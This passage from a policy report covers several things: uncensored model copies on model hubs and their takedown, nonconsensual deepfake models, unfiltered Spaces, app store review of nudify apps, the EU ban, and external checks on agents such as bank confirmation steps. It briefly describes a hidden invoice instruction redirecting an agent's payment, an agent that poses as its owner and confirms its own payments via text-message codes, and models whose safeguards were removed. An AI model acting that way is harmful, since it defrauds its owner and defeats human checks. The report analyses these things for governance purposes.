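The compressed copies are the ones that suit home computers. About 41% of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which an ordinary gaming PC or good laptop can run. The people who make the copies mostly don't make the originals. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers did both.

### What a takedown removes

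10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce supply. Originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, under other accounts, in other formats and sometimes on other hubs. If Hugging Face removes the original, the copies stay up, and anyone who has one can upload it again.

But in the same data, three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. Producers are much more scattered, and 61% of them published only one model. A hub would therefore reduce supply more by dealing with a few redistributors than by pursuing a thousand producers.

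This would have a limited effect. Without the three largest accounts, 3,959 copies would remain, an average of slightly more than one per original. Other redistributors could replace the missing copies fairly quickly, since much of the work is automated. The largest account takes requests from the public, and its users could make those requests elsewhere.

Banning whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models. One of the three accounts belongs to a student who has published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were in 10a Labs' count of uncensored copies. Removing individual files would be fairer, though it takes more work.

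A partial test came when the second-largest redistributor and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face, after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs states that copies of those models persist elsewhere, which is very likely true of many of them, but it gives no count. It also does not establish whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner closed it. Nobody seems to have published the most useful evidence, which would be how many of the 936 models are still easy to find and whether people downloaded fewer of them afterwards.

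### The pull of easy access

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes. Most have a small following, with about seven stars each on average.

The instructions for 43% of these applications mention Ollama, and those for 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the Ollama library offers it and developers can install it with one command.

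The timing also suggests that developers responded more to convenience than to the number of models on offer. The number of new applications started to climb in mid-2025, as the Ollama library matured. Production of uncensored models jumped later, in November, from about 89 a month to about 338, after new software made them much easier to produce.

This is good evidence that convenience matters, but the 43% should be read with caution. Ollama is also a program for running models, including files from other places, so an application that mentions it doesn't necessarily use its library. Other things also changed in mid-2025, including the quality of small models. Still, if hundreds of applications rely on one convenient listing, a single company can decide to remove it. Casual developers might then settle for the ordinary model that appears in its place, though a determined one would find another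 copy within the hour. How much this kind of obstacle helps is part of a wider dispute.

### Where to draw the line

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but whether removing a model's safeguards counts as designing it for those purposes is less clear. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Similar models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, which users could get by accepting some conditions. Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated them differently.

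A developer of software for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that the software merely turns a model into an answering machine. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. Both are partly right. Many people want an uncensored model for fiction, or because they are tired of refusals, and a criminal with some skill doesn't need the hub. A takedown could stop people who want to do harm but lack the skill or patience to prepare a model themselves.

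A rule based on how uploaders advertise their models is easy to apply, but uploaders can avoid it by changing the description. A better rule would consider what the underlying model can do. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, once its safeguards were gone, complied with every harmful request in a separate set. An uncensored copy of that model deserves far more scrutiny than one of a small model that can barely write a short script.

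The most capable models are also too big for a home computer, so someone who wants to run one usually has to rent servers, and the server operator can apply its own checks. The hub's decision will matter more as small models catch up.

A check before the first upload has an advantage over any later takedown because nobody has a copy yet. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, held back the parameters for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. But the maker decides whether to release the parameters and can't undo the release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the model after release.

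### The models that left Civitai

A much larger takedown involved image models. Civitai, a hub for image generation, hosted tens of thousands of small add-on models that each reproduce the likeness of a real person, usually a female celebrity. Many people used them to make sexual images without the person's consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned these models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that it had deleted at least 50,000 of them.

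Civitai had given uploaders some notice, and its users organised an archive. By July, more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The users gave them uninformative names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website listed what each one was and where to download it. Demoting the models in Hugging Face's search results would have made little difference to anyone who knew about that site.

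Hugging Face reacted slowly. A week after the first article, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up and that a few accounts had uploaded most of them. When Transformer's journalists sent the company a list of links, it removed some of the models but left others up, and didn't ban the main uploaders. A spokeswoman said the team was always working to identify material that broke its rules, and asked people to report any they found.

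The company could have found many of these models without waiting for reports. Civitai identifies each file by a fingerprint, and the archive's website lets users search by fingerprint. A hub with a list of the deleted models' fingerprints could have blocked every unaltered copy, even if it had been renamed. This method is less useful for uncensored language models, because compressing a model produces a new file with a different fingerprint.

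The 5,000 models that reappeared are about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted, although people usually cite this episode to show that bans only move the problem. The true share was certainly higher, since 404 Media counted only the models it could trace on one site, and the archivists were still uploading. They may also have saved the most popular models first. Even so, many casual Civitai users would never have heard of the archive.

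Whether fewer people made such images after the ban is unknown. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed data on thousands of downloadable models from Civitai and Hugging Face shortly before the ban. This could serve as a baseline, but there seems to be no matching study from afterwards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (December 2025) found that sexual AI videos online came disproportionately from a small number of models, whose variants people got largely from a few platforms, still including Civitai. That supports the argument for acting on distributors, but it also shows that banning one kind of model left much untouched.

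### Filters on hosted Spaces

Hugging Face also runs models for people. Anyone can publish a small application, called a Space, that visitors use free in their browser without installing anything. Because the model runs on a server, someone other than the user can filter requests and results, unlike with a downloaded model.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a July report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined how often anyone does this. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for sexual content or anything similar, and none checked the user's request or any uploaded picture. They then gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked in plain words for a topless version,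 and seven produced one.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 650) were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, almost always a woman. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

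Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73% as a minimum, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual content. It could also be too high. To protect privacy, they didn't record who sent each request, so someone who reworded a request after an error would be counted more than once. The finding about missing filters is firmer, although reading a Space's code wouldn't reveal a check that Hugging Face applies elsewhere. Whatever the exact share, hundreds of such requests reached a few new, unadvertised Spaces within a week.

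Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive on 30 July, citing the company's response to the magazine *WIRED* (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on it, but said that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked the company to explain the technical obstacle, describe how it reviews a Space before the public can use it, and say how many Spaces it had removed, with answers due by 20 August.

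The technical objection has some force, since Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces, each running its author's own code, and one filter would not fit them all. But the company could test each Space before listing it, much as Bouchaud and Semenzin did by hand, instead of inspecting every request. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automates these tests and had already identified Spaces capable of producing such images. Hugging Face could start with the most popular image editors, which would cover a lot of use with few tests.

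If the model behind a Space can also be downloaded, a filter on the Space doesn't affect people who run the model at home. The filter would still affect a large share of the abuse because, as Bouchaud and Semenzin note, people who make these images typically use hosted services rather than their own machines.

### Pressure from governments and buyers

In 2024 Gorwa and Veale judged that model hubs fell between the laws on online platforms and the laws on AI, and were largely regulating themselves. That is changing, though most of the pressure still comes from publicity. Loupia reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) that France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police unit for illegal content online. Stan points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people,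 report finds* (2026) that an EU ban on undressing apps could fail to cover the same tools when they are hosted on a hub.

NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026). NVIDIA can afford more moderators, but it also sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the catalogue large.

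In the United States, Congress has paid more attention to where models come from. On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of the use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, but which later took years and billions of dollars to remove. They also warn that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and Cohere's test of an Alibaba model gives that some support.

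*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

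Rules for government contractors can work without a hub's cooperation, because a company that wants the contract has to account for the software it uses, but they don't apply to someone running an agent at home. Banning models by country of origin would also do little about uncensored models, since 10a Labs traced 57% of them to Western originals and 38% to Chinese ones. If hubs had to drop Chinese models, home users would lose some of the best models they can run, including Qwen3.8 27B.

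### What removal would cost legitimate users

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team needed a model to analyse an attack in which an autonomous AI agent had taken tens of thousands of actions against the company's systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the team first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards interfered with the work, so the team used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents this as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier, at a time when the makers of closed models are lobbying against them.

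Security researchers have legitimate uses for a model that will write an exploit, and so do people who study how safeguards fail. A broad ban would burden them most, because they follow the rules, while criminals would get their copies from an archive. This is a strong argument against removing open-weight models in general, but a weaker one for leaving up every uncensored copy, particularly those whose uploaders advertise them for attacks.

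Gating could reduce that drawback if the hub ran it. Hugging Face could require a verified identity and a stated purpose before anyone downloads an uncensored version of a highly capable model, without restricting the thousands of small ones. Approved users could still leak the file, but researchers would keep their access and casual users could no longer download it with one click. The hub would then hold a list of people who had requested such models, which some researchers would dislike and an attacker might well want to steal.

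Even a strict hub would do little to prevent the five hundred fake invoices, because an ordinary model will write an invoice for anyone who asks, and the request need not show that the invoice is fake.

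## The case for app store review

Phone owners have much less choice about where they get apps than people downloading models, who can switch hubs if they dislike one's rules. In most countries an iPhone accepts apps only from Apple's App Store, and most Android users outside China rely on Google Play, so two companies can inspect nearly all the software people put on their phones. They can refuse an app, remove it later and sometimes disable copies already installed. They also know who the developer is and handle many of the payments, so a ban hurts a developer more than it would on ClawHub.

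Apple says that last year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets*). That is a lot of enforcement, but the figures don't show how much Apple misses.

### From submission to removal

A developer uploads the finished app with a description of its features. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require any servers the app relies on to be running so that the reviewer can test it. Apple scans the app for malware and a person checks it against the guidelines. If it passes, Apple signs it, and the iPhone checks the signature before running the app. Updates go through the same process.

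Apple told 9to5Mac in June 2026 that a human still reviews every submission, with growing help from AI tools. Well over 1,000 submissions arrive each hour. To spend ten minutes on each, Apple would need about 170 reviewers on duty at all times, or roughly 700 full-time staff, so reviewers can't explore everything a complicated app might do.

When Apple takes an app down, copies already on phones normally keep working but get no more updates. Google's Play Protect, the malware scanner on most Android phones, can disable or delete an installed app it judges harmful, even one that came from outside the store.

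Macs are more open than iPhones, and how closely Apple looks at a program depends on how it arrives.

| How the program reaches the Mac | What Apple checks first | What Apple can do later |
|---|---|---|
| From the Mac App Store | Malware scan and human review against the full guidelines | Remove it from the store and close the developer's account |
| From a website, notarised | Automated malware scan | Revoke its approval, so that Macs refuse to open it |
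| By a command typed in the terminal | Usually nothing | Block it if it matches known malware |

Developers get a Mac program notarised by sending it to Apple, which scans it and returns an approval without judging its purpose. macOS checks for that approval when someone first opens a program downloaded with a browser. Command-line installers usually don't attach the marker that triggers this check.

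### Rules that bear on agents

Apple's most important rule for agents requires an iPhone app to be self-contained, keep to its own storage area, and not download or run code that changes what it does. Apple makes a narrow exception for apps that teach programming. It revised the guidelines in June and October, but neither the comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) nor Rijo's list of the October changes includes this rule. An agent like OpenClaw does nearly everything the rule forbids, since it writes and runs scripts, installs skills and opens files across the machine.

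Apple lets an app offer chatbots, plug-ins and small web programs that weren't in the file Apple reviewed. The developer is responsible for all of these add-ons and must provide an index of them. The add-ons can't use the phone's own functions without Apple's permission, and the app needs the user's consent each time it shares data with one. The developer of an agent app that offered everything on ClawHub would be responsible for more than 67,000 skills.

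Developers must also tell users and get their permission before sending personal data to an outside AI company. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* dates the stricter disclosure rules to November 2025. These rules matter for a local harness that uses a remote model, but not for a fully local model, which doesn't send data to an outside company.

Google Play also bars apps from downloading executable code from elsewhere, except code that has only indirect access to the phone, such as JavaScript on a web page. An Android agent that taps through other apps generally relies on the accessibility service. Google built this service for disabled users and limits which apps may use it.

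Neither Apple nor Google appears to treat a model's parameters as code. PocketPal AI, an app available in both stores, lets people download open-weight models from Hugging Face and run them on their phones. A reviewer can approve such an app without testing the models its users later load, which could be uncensored. That leaves the model hub to check them.

### Apps that write apps

The rule on downloaded code is an obstacle for "vibe coding" apps, in which a user describes a program and a model writes it. In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* reported that Apple was holding up updates to several of them, including Replit. Replit had not been able to update its app since January, and the company partly blamed the delay for the app's fall from first to third among free developer tools.

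Critics noted that these apps compete with Xcode, Apple's programming tool, and let people build software that never passes through the App Store. Apple replied that it has no rule specifically against them and that its guidelines are meant to encourage innovation while preserving safety.

The safety concern is real, because reviewing an app achieves little if the app can become a different one the next day. But a web browser also runs whatever program a website sends it, and Apple accepts this because the browser confines those programs. Apple could allow generated code on the same terms, with no more access than a web page gets. It may be moving in a similar direction, since Apfelpatient, a small site that covers Apple, reported in June that the company was working on opening the App Store to AI agents.

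### Undressing apps as a test

The best evidence on how well the stores enforce their rules comes from "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. Both stores ban these apps. Apple prohibits overtly sexual material, and Google Play also prohibits apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Nudify apps should be easy to detect, because anyone can test one by uploading a picture.

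In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 55 "nudify" apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. The group and CNBC had contacted Apple the week before. Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reports that Apple then removed 28 of the apps. Bonifield in The Verge adds that Apple later restored two and that Google suspended "several". Apple therefore removed a net 26 of the 47 apps, even though it had a list of them.

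When the group looked again in April, the stores were still approving some of these apps, and their advertising and search suggestions sometimes led users to them, according to its parent body's announcement, Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions about 38 apps found across both stores earlier in the year, with 483 million downloads between them. Many of those downloads were probably for ordinary photo editing. The lower count isn't evidence of a decline, because the April investigation concentrated on what the stores' search and advertising turned up.

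Counts like these can't show what share of apps break the rules, because the investigators went looking for offenders. A working paper from Cornell and Georgetown comes closer to measuring that share. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* reports that the researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They could use 109 to make nude images of people without consent, another 16 refused only some attempts, and the remaining 30 passed. Most of the apps presented themselves as harmless fun, so a reviewer who checked only the advertised feature might well have approved them.

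Some developers hide the feature. In November, *WIRED* exposed a network of more than 400 linked apps and websites, many posing as language tutors or workout coaches. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes *WIRED*'s explanation of how the apps worked. When someone installed one, it sent details such as their language and where they had come from to a server, which decided whether to show the innocent version or the explicit one. Arriving through an advertisement on one of Meta's platforms seemed to be one trigger for the explicit version. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

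Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026). The total of 400 includes websites and Android apps, so those 19 may have been most of the apps Apple could remove.

Apple had tightened its wording only two weeks earlier. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes a revised rule that names nonconsensual intimate imagery and a new rule against apps that change their behaviour after approval. Apple acknowledged that it had already banned both. Tsai, a Mac developer, argues that app review can only punish this kind of switch, not prevent it. That is true of a single inspection before release, but Apple could also install published apps as ordinary customers do, including from different countries and through advertisements, and catch some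 of these switches before journalists do.

### What this implies for agents

Reviewers would probably do worse at catching owners' misuse of agents than they have at catching undressing apps. An undressing app has a forbidden function that a tester can find, but the fake invoices can be made with functions that any useful office agent has. Agent errors are no easier to find, because a reviewer with a few minutes and a demo account is unlikely to encounter the conditions that make an agent pay a bill twice.

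A malicious agent app, built to steal from its users, is a closer match. The hidden network is a bad sign for app store review of such apps, because an agent's behaviour normally depends on a remote model and instructions that its developer can change at any time without submitting an update. The same setup would look suspicious in a workout app. On the other hand, Apple acted on 28 apps within about a week of receiving a list. If researchers found that an agent app was stealing passwords, the stores could stop new installations just as quickly.

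### The EU ban

Making and selling undressing tools has also been illegal in the European Union since 2 December 2026. The ban comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The regulation adds three provisions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, and covers both nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

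According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the May agreement was meant to bar companies from putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban was also meant to apply to deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI systems professionally.

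The requirement for safety measures could have the widest effect, because it also applies to developers who never mention undressing. Any of the 109 face-swapping apps that are on sale in Europe would need a filter or something equally effective. Regulators and courts will have to settle what counts as reasonable.

The ban doesn't name app stores or model hubs. The AI Act defines placing a system on the market as supplying it there for the first time, which the developer normally does. However, under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, a hosting service can be liable for illegal material that it knows about and leaves up. Stores and hubs therefore have good reason to act on reports of illegal material, but much less reason to search for it. Hubs also have another possible defence, because a model file on its own may not count as an AI system.

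The AI Act's duties on deployers also don't cover purely personal use. Someone who runs an image model at home to make fake nude images of a neighbour would have to be prosecuted under national criminal law instead.

American campaigners want to hold the stores themselves responsible. In May, a coalition of 55 groups, including EPIC (2026), asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google for offering these apps.

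### How desktop agents get installed

Few agents that run on computers are installed through app stores. Users usually install OpenClaw with a terminal command that downloads and runs an installation script, or from npm. Claude Code, Codex's command-line version, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code are installed in much the same ways. Desktop apps such as Claude's usually come from the maker's website, so on a Mac they are notarised but not reviewed. OpenAI's ChatGPT app for Windows is an exception, because it comes through the Microsoft Store.

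OpenClaw in its present form couldn't get into the Mac App Store. Apple requires apps in the store to run in a sandbox, forbids them to download code that adds features, and allows updates only through the store. An agent that followed these rules could still read a folder of invoices that its owner had selected, but it couldn't install a new program to read scanned invoices.

The owner messages her agent through WhatsApp on her phone. Apple and Google have reviewed WhatsApp, but the agent runs on her computer, so neither company can see it through her phone.

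### Installing apps outside the stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let iPhone users there install apps from other marketplaces and from developers' websites. Japan has opened iPhones to other marketplaces too, and since June Apple's guidelines have referred more generally to "some markets".

These apps still need Apple's notarisation, which on an iPhone involves a shorter version of the review rules that omits the ban on sexual material but keeps the ban on downloaded code. Opening the iPhone to these apps has therefore barely helped agents like OpenClaw. It did make it possible to offer an undressing app that was open about its purpose, at least until the EU ban took effect.

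Android has always let people install apps from outside Google Play, known as sideloading, but Google is adding an identity check that requires developers to register with Google and list their apps, including those they distribute only outside Google Play. Under the timetable in Google's *Android developer verification*, the requirement applies from 30 September 2026 only to apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with worldwide expansion in 2027. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* still describes an earlier plan, which covered every app installed on a certified phone in those four countries from September 2026.

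People can still install apps from unverified developers after a one-time set-up that includes a restart and a 24-hour wait, as Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) describes. The wait could protect someone whom a scammer is rushing into installing a fake banking app. It delays a determined owner by one day, or not at all if she installs the app from a computer with ADB, a developers' tool that Google has exempted.

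Google learns from verification who published an app, but not what the app does. Verification makes bans harder to evade, because a banned developer needs a new identity as well as a new account. As on npm, it does not help when an attacker takes over a genuine developer's account.

### Power over rivals and speech

A company that can remove dangerous agents can also remove its competitors' agents. Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of app review, says in posts that Tsai quotes that he kept the guidelines vague on purpose so that reviewers could deal with new kinds of app. He thinks this works only if reviewers explain their decisions. He describes a case in which Apple closed the account of an AI photo app's developer, citing dishonest conduct in a letter that named no app, date or screenshot. According to Shoemaker, a separate fraud team used to make such decisions, but since about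 mid-2026 the reviewers have made them without apparent oversight. He is now judging from outside the company, but any developer would find it hard to answer a letter without details.

Lawful speech is also at risk. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department asked it to. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks. According to Apple World Today, Apple threatened to remove Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, over sexualised deepfakes but didn't. This suggests that powerful developers may get more patience than small ones.

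Governments can also use app stores for routine regulation. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that since November developers have been able to file declarations through Apple for generative AI apps in mainland China. If most agents came through two stores, a government that wanted to ban an agent would need to persuade only two companies.

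Apple generally answers that its rules keep users safe and that anyone who can't accept them has "the open Internet". The web is a poor substitute for an agent, because a web page can't run commands on the phone or open another app's files. Google answers that sideloading is "not going anywhere" and that its identity check is aimed at bad actors. Google's answer is more convincing as long as it keeps the 24-hour route and the ADB exemption.

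## The case for checks outside the machine: services and chips

A fully local agent still depends on other people's computers. It needs a bank to pay an invoice and a mail provider to send one, and those companies can set conditions regardless of how the owner has configured her machine. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses this dependence to argue for outside checks. A bank, shop or website could require an agent to identify itself or show that a real person is responsible for it.

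Chan and colleagues wrote mainly about hosted agents, which they expected to account for much of the activity because the best models were available only from companies that ran them. Such a company can label its agents, watch for trouble and keep logs. For agents that people run on their own hardware or on rented servers, Chan and colleagues proposed that the services an agent uses and the companies that rent out computing power could do part of that job.

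### Identifiers and approved agents

An agent identifier can be as simple as a line in a request stating that an AI agent sent it. A fuller version would identify a specific agent and come with an "agent card" listing its underlying model, test results, tools and the people responsible for it. If the agent took part in a scam, an investigator could trace the transaction to the card, and the card to a person or company.

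An agent can avoid this by clicking and typing in an ordinary browser, as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest tests that distinguish people from software, and identity checks for risky actions, but they acknowledge that agents may learn to pass the tests or use forged documents. They also expect many developers to identify their agents because an interface built for software is easier to use than a web page. That is plausible for an honest owner, but a fraudster would use the web page despite the inconvenience.

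Companies that rent out servers could notice a customer running a very large number of agents and ask for proof that suitable checks are in place. This could matter for models such as GLM-5.3 that are too big for a home computer. However, a customer who rents one server to run an uncensored copy would hardly stand out, and a rental company cannot see a model running at home.

Chan and colleagues also describe a serious drawback. If useful services accepted only agents from approved companies, people would have to use those companies, even ones that log everything or whose agents work badly in the user's language. Owners of local agents would suffer most, because no company vouches for their agents.

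As one remedy, they propose free, open-source identifiers modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. A Let's Encrypt certificate shows only that someone controls a web address. A free agent identifier would similarly show who holds a key, not that the agent is safe, so the easier it is to get, the less a bank learns from it. Their other suggestions avoid some of this problem by requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or only from businesses.

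### One payment by a fully local agent

Suppose the invoice agent runs entirely on the owner's computer and pays a supplier €1,800 through her bank's website.

1. The agent signs in with the password saved in her browser. The bank checks the password and recognises the computer.
2. The agent enters the supplier's name, account number and the amount. Banks in the UK and the euro area compare the name with the account holder's and warn of a mismatch.
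3. The bank asks her to confirm the amount and recipient on her phone, and she approves with her fingerprint.
4. The bank compares the payment with her usual ones, then sends it or holds it.

The bank has good evidence that the login is hers, that the name matches the account, and that someone with access to her phone approved this payment. It can't tell whether she or a program filled in the form, what she asked the program to do, or whether the invoice is genuine.

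If a hidden instruction in an invoice changed the account number but left the supplier's name, the second step would probably reveal the change, unless the agent clicked past the warning. The double payment would pass all four steps, although a bank could question two payments for the same amount with the same invoice number.

An agent that poses as its owner mainly weakens the first and last steps. It uses her computer and her password, and after a few months the bank considers its payments normal. The phone confirmation is more reliable, but only while the agent can't access the phone. Some owners pair their phones with OpenClaw, and if the bank sends its code by text message, an agent that can read the owner's messages can confirm its own payment.

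A bank that knew it was dealing with an agent could require a fingerprint every time, or let the agent pay only existing suppliers up to a daily limit. This would be the main benefit of an identifier in banking, since the bank already knows who the customer is.

Outside services are also among the few checks that can hinder the owner who sends five hundred fake invoices. Gmail limits a personal account to about 500 recipients a day. More importantly, she needs a bank account for the victims to pay into, and the bank has checked her identity and can freeze the account after the first complaints. She can spread out the emails or use someone else's account, as fraudsters did long before AI, but she can't remove either obstacle by changing the software on her machine.

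### Signed requests and payment schemes

Browsers send websites a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the program. Anyone can edit this text, so websites can't rely on it to detect an agent whose developer wants the agent hidden.

In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began to support signed requests. The company behind an agent publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature. OpenAI adopted the method for its ChatGPT agent. A stranger can't forge the signature, but an agent can still leave it out and look like a person with a browser. A site that wanted to exclude unsigned agents would have to challenge every unsigned visitor, including nearly all its human ones.

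The payment networks started their own schemes that year. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them a substitute card number that works only within set limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests to show a shop that it is dealing with an approved agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a "mandate", a record of what she has authorised the agent to buy. There seem to be no public figures on how much fraud or error any of these has prevented.

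A mandate supplies evidence of what the owner wanted, which the bank lacked in the invoice example. But these schemes are mainly for shopping, whereas firms usually pay suppliers by bank transfer. An owner who has put together her own agent may also have no company that can register it.

Even a perfect record of her wishes doesn't show that the bill is real. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes collecting independent evidence before any high-risk action. The agent first declares what it intends to do and receives a unique number for that request. It then gathers signed statements from separate sources. Each statement is tied to that number and valid for a short time. A fixed rule determines whether the evidence is sufficient. The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't hold the signing keys.

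In the invoice example, the supplier's accounting system could sign a statement that the bill exists and is still unpaid. This would prevent the double payment, which nearly every other check misses. But the supplier would need suitable software, and Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept, illustrated with software releases and medical prescriptions. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the method covers only actions that someone has designated as high-risk, and that it doesn't establish the agent's reason for taking them. A fraudster can split a harmful plan into steps that each have proper evidence.

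### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is the main legal test of a website's power to refuse agents. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's machine and includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives its next instructions from them, so Comet combines a local harness with a remote model.

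In August 2025 Amazon added agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to robots.txt, the file it uses to ask automated visitors to keep out, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Compliance is voluntary. Amazon also set up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet browser. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that Perplexity got round the barrier with an update within 24 hours. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the assistant's user-agent string.

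Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals soon paused the order and vacated it on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

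The law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that its user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since much of it concerned the risk that the assistant would not choose the best price or delivery option.

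Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request, which left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that Amazon can't use the hacking laws to keep out agents that run on a shopper's own machine. This conclusion goes a little further than the ruling, which covers only the facts of this case and leaves open whether a company with more control over its agent could be liable. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

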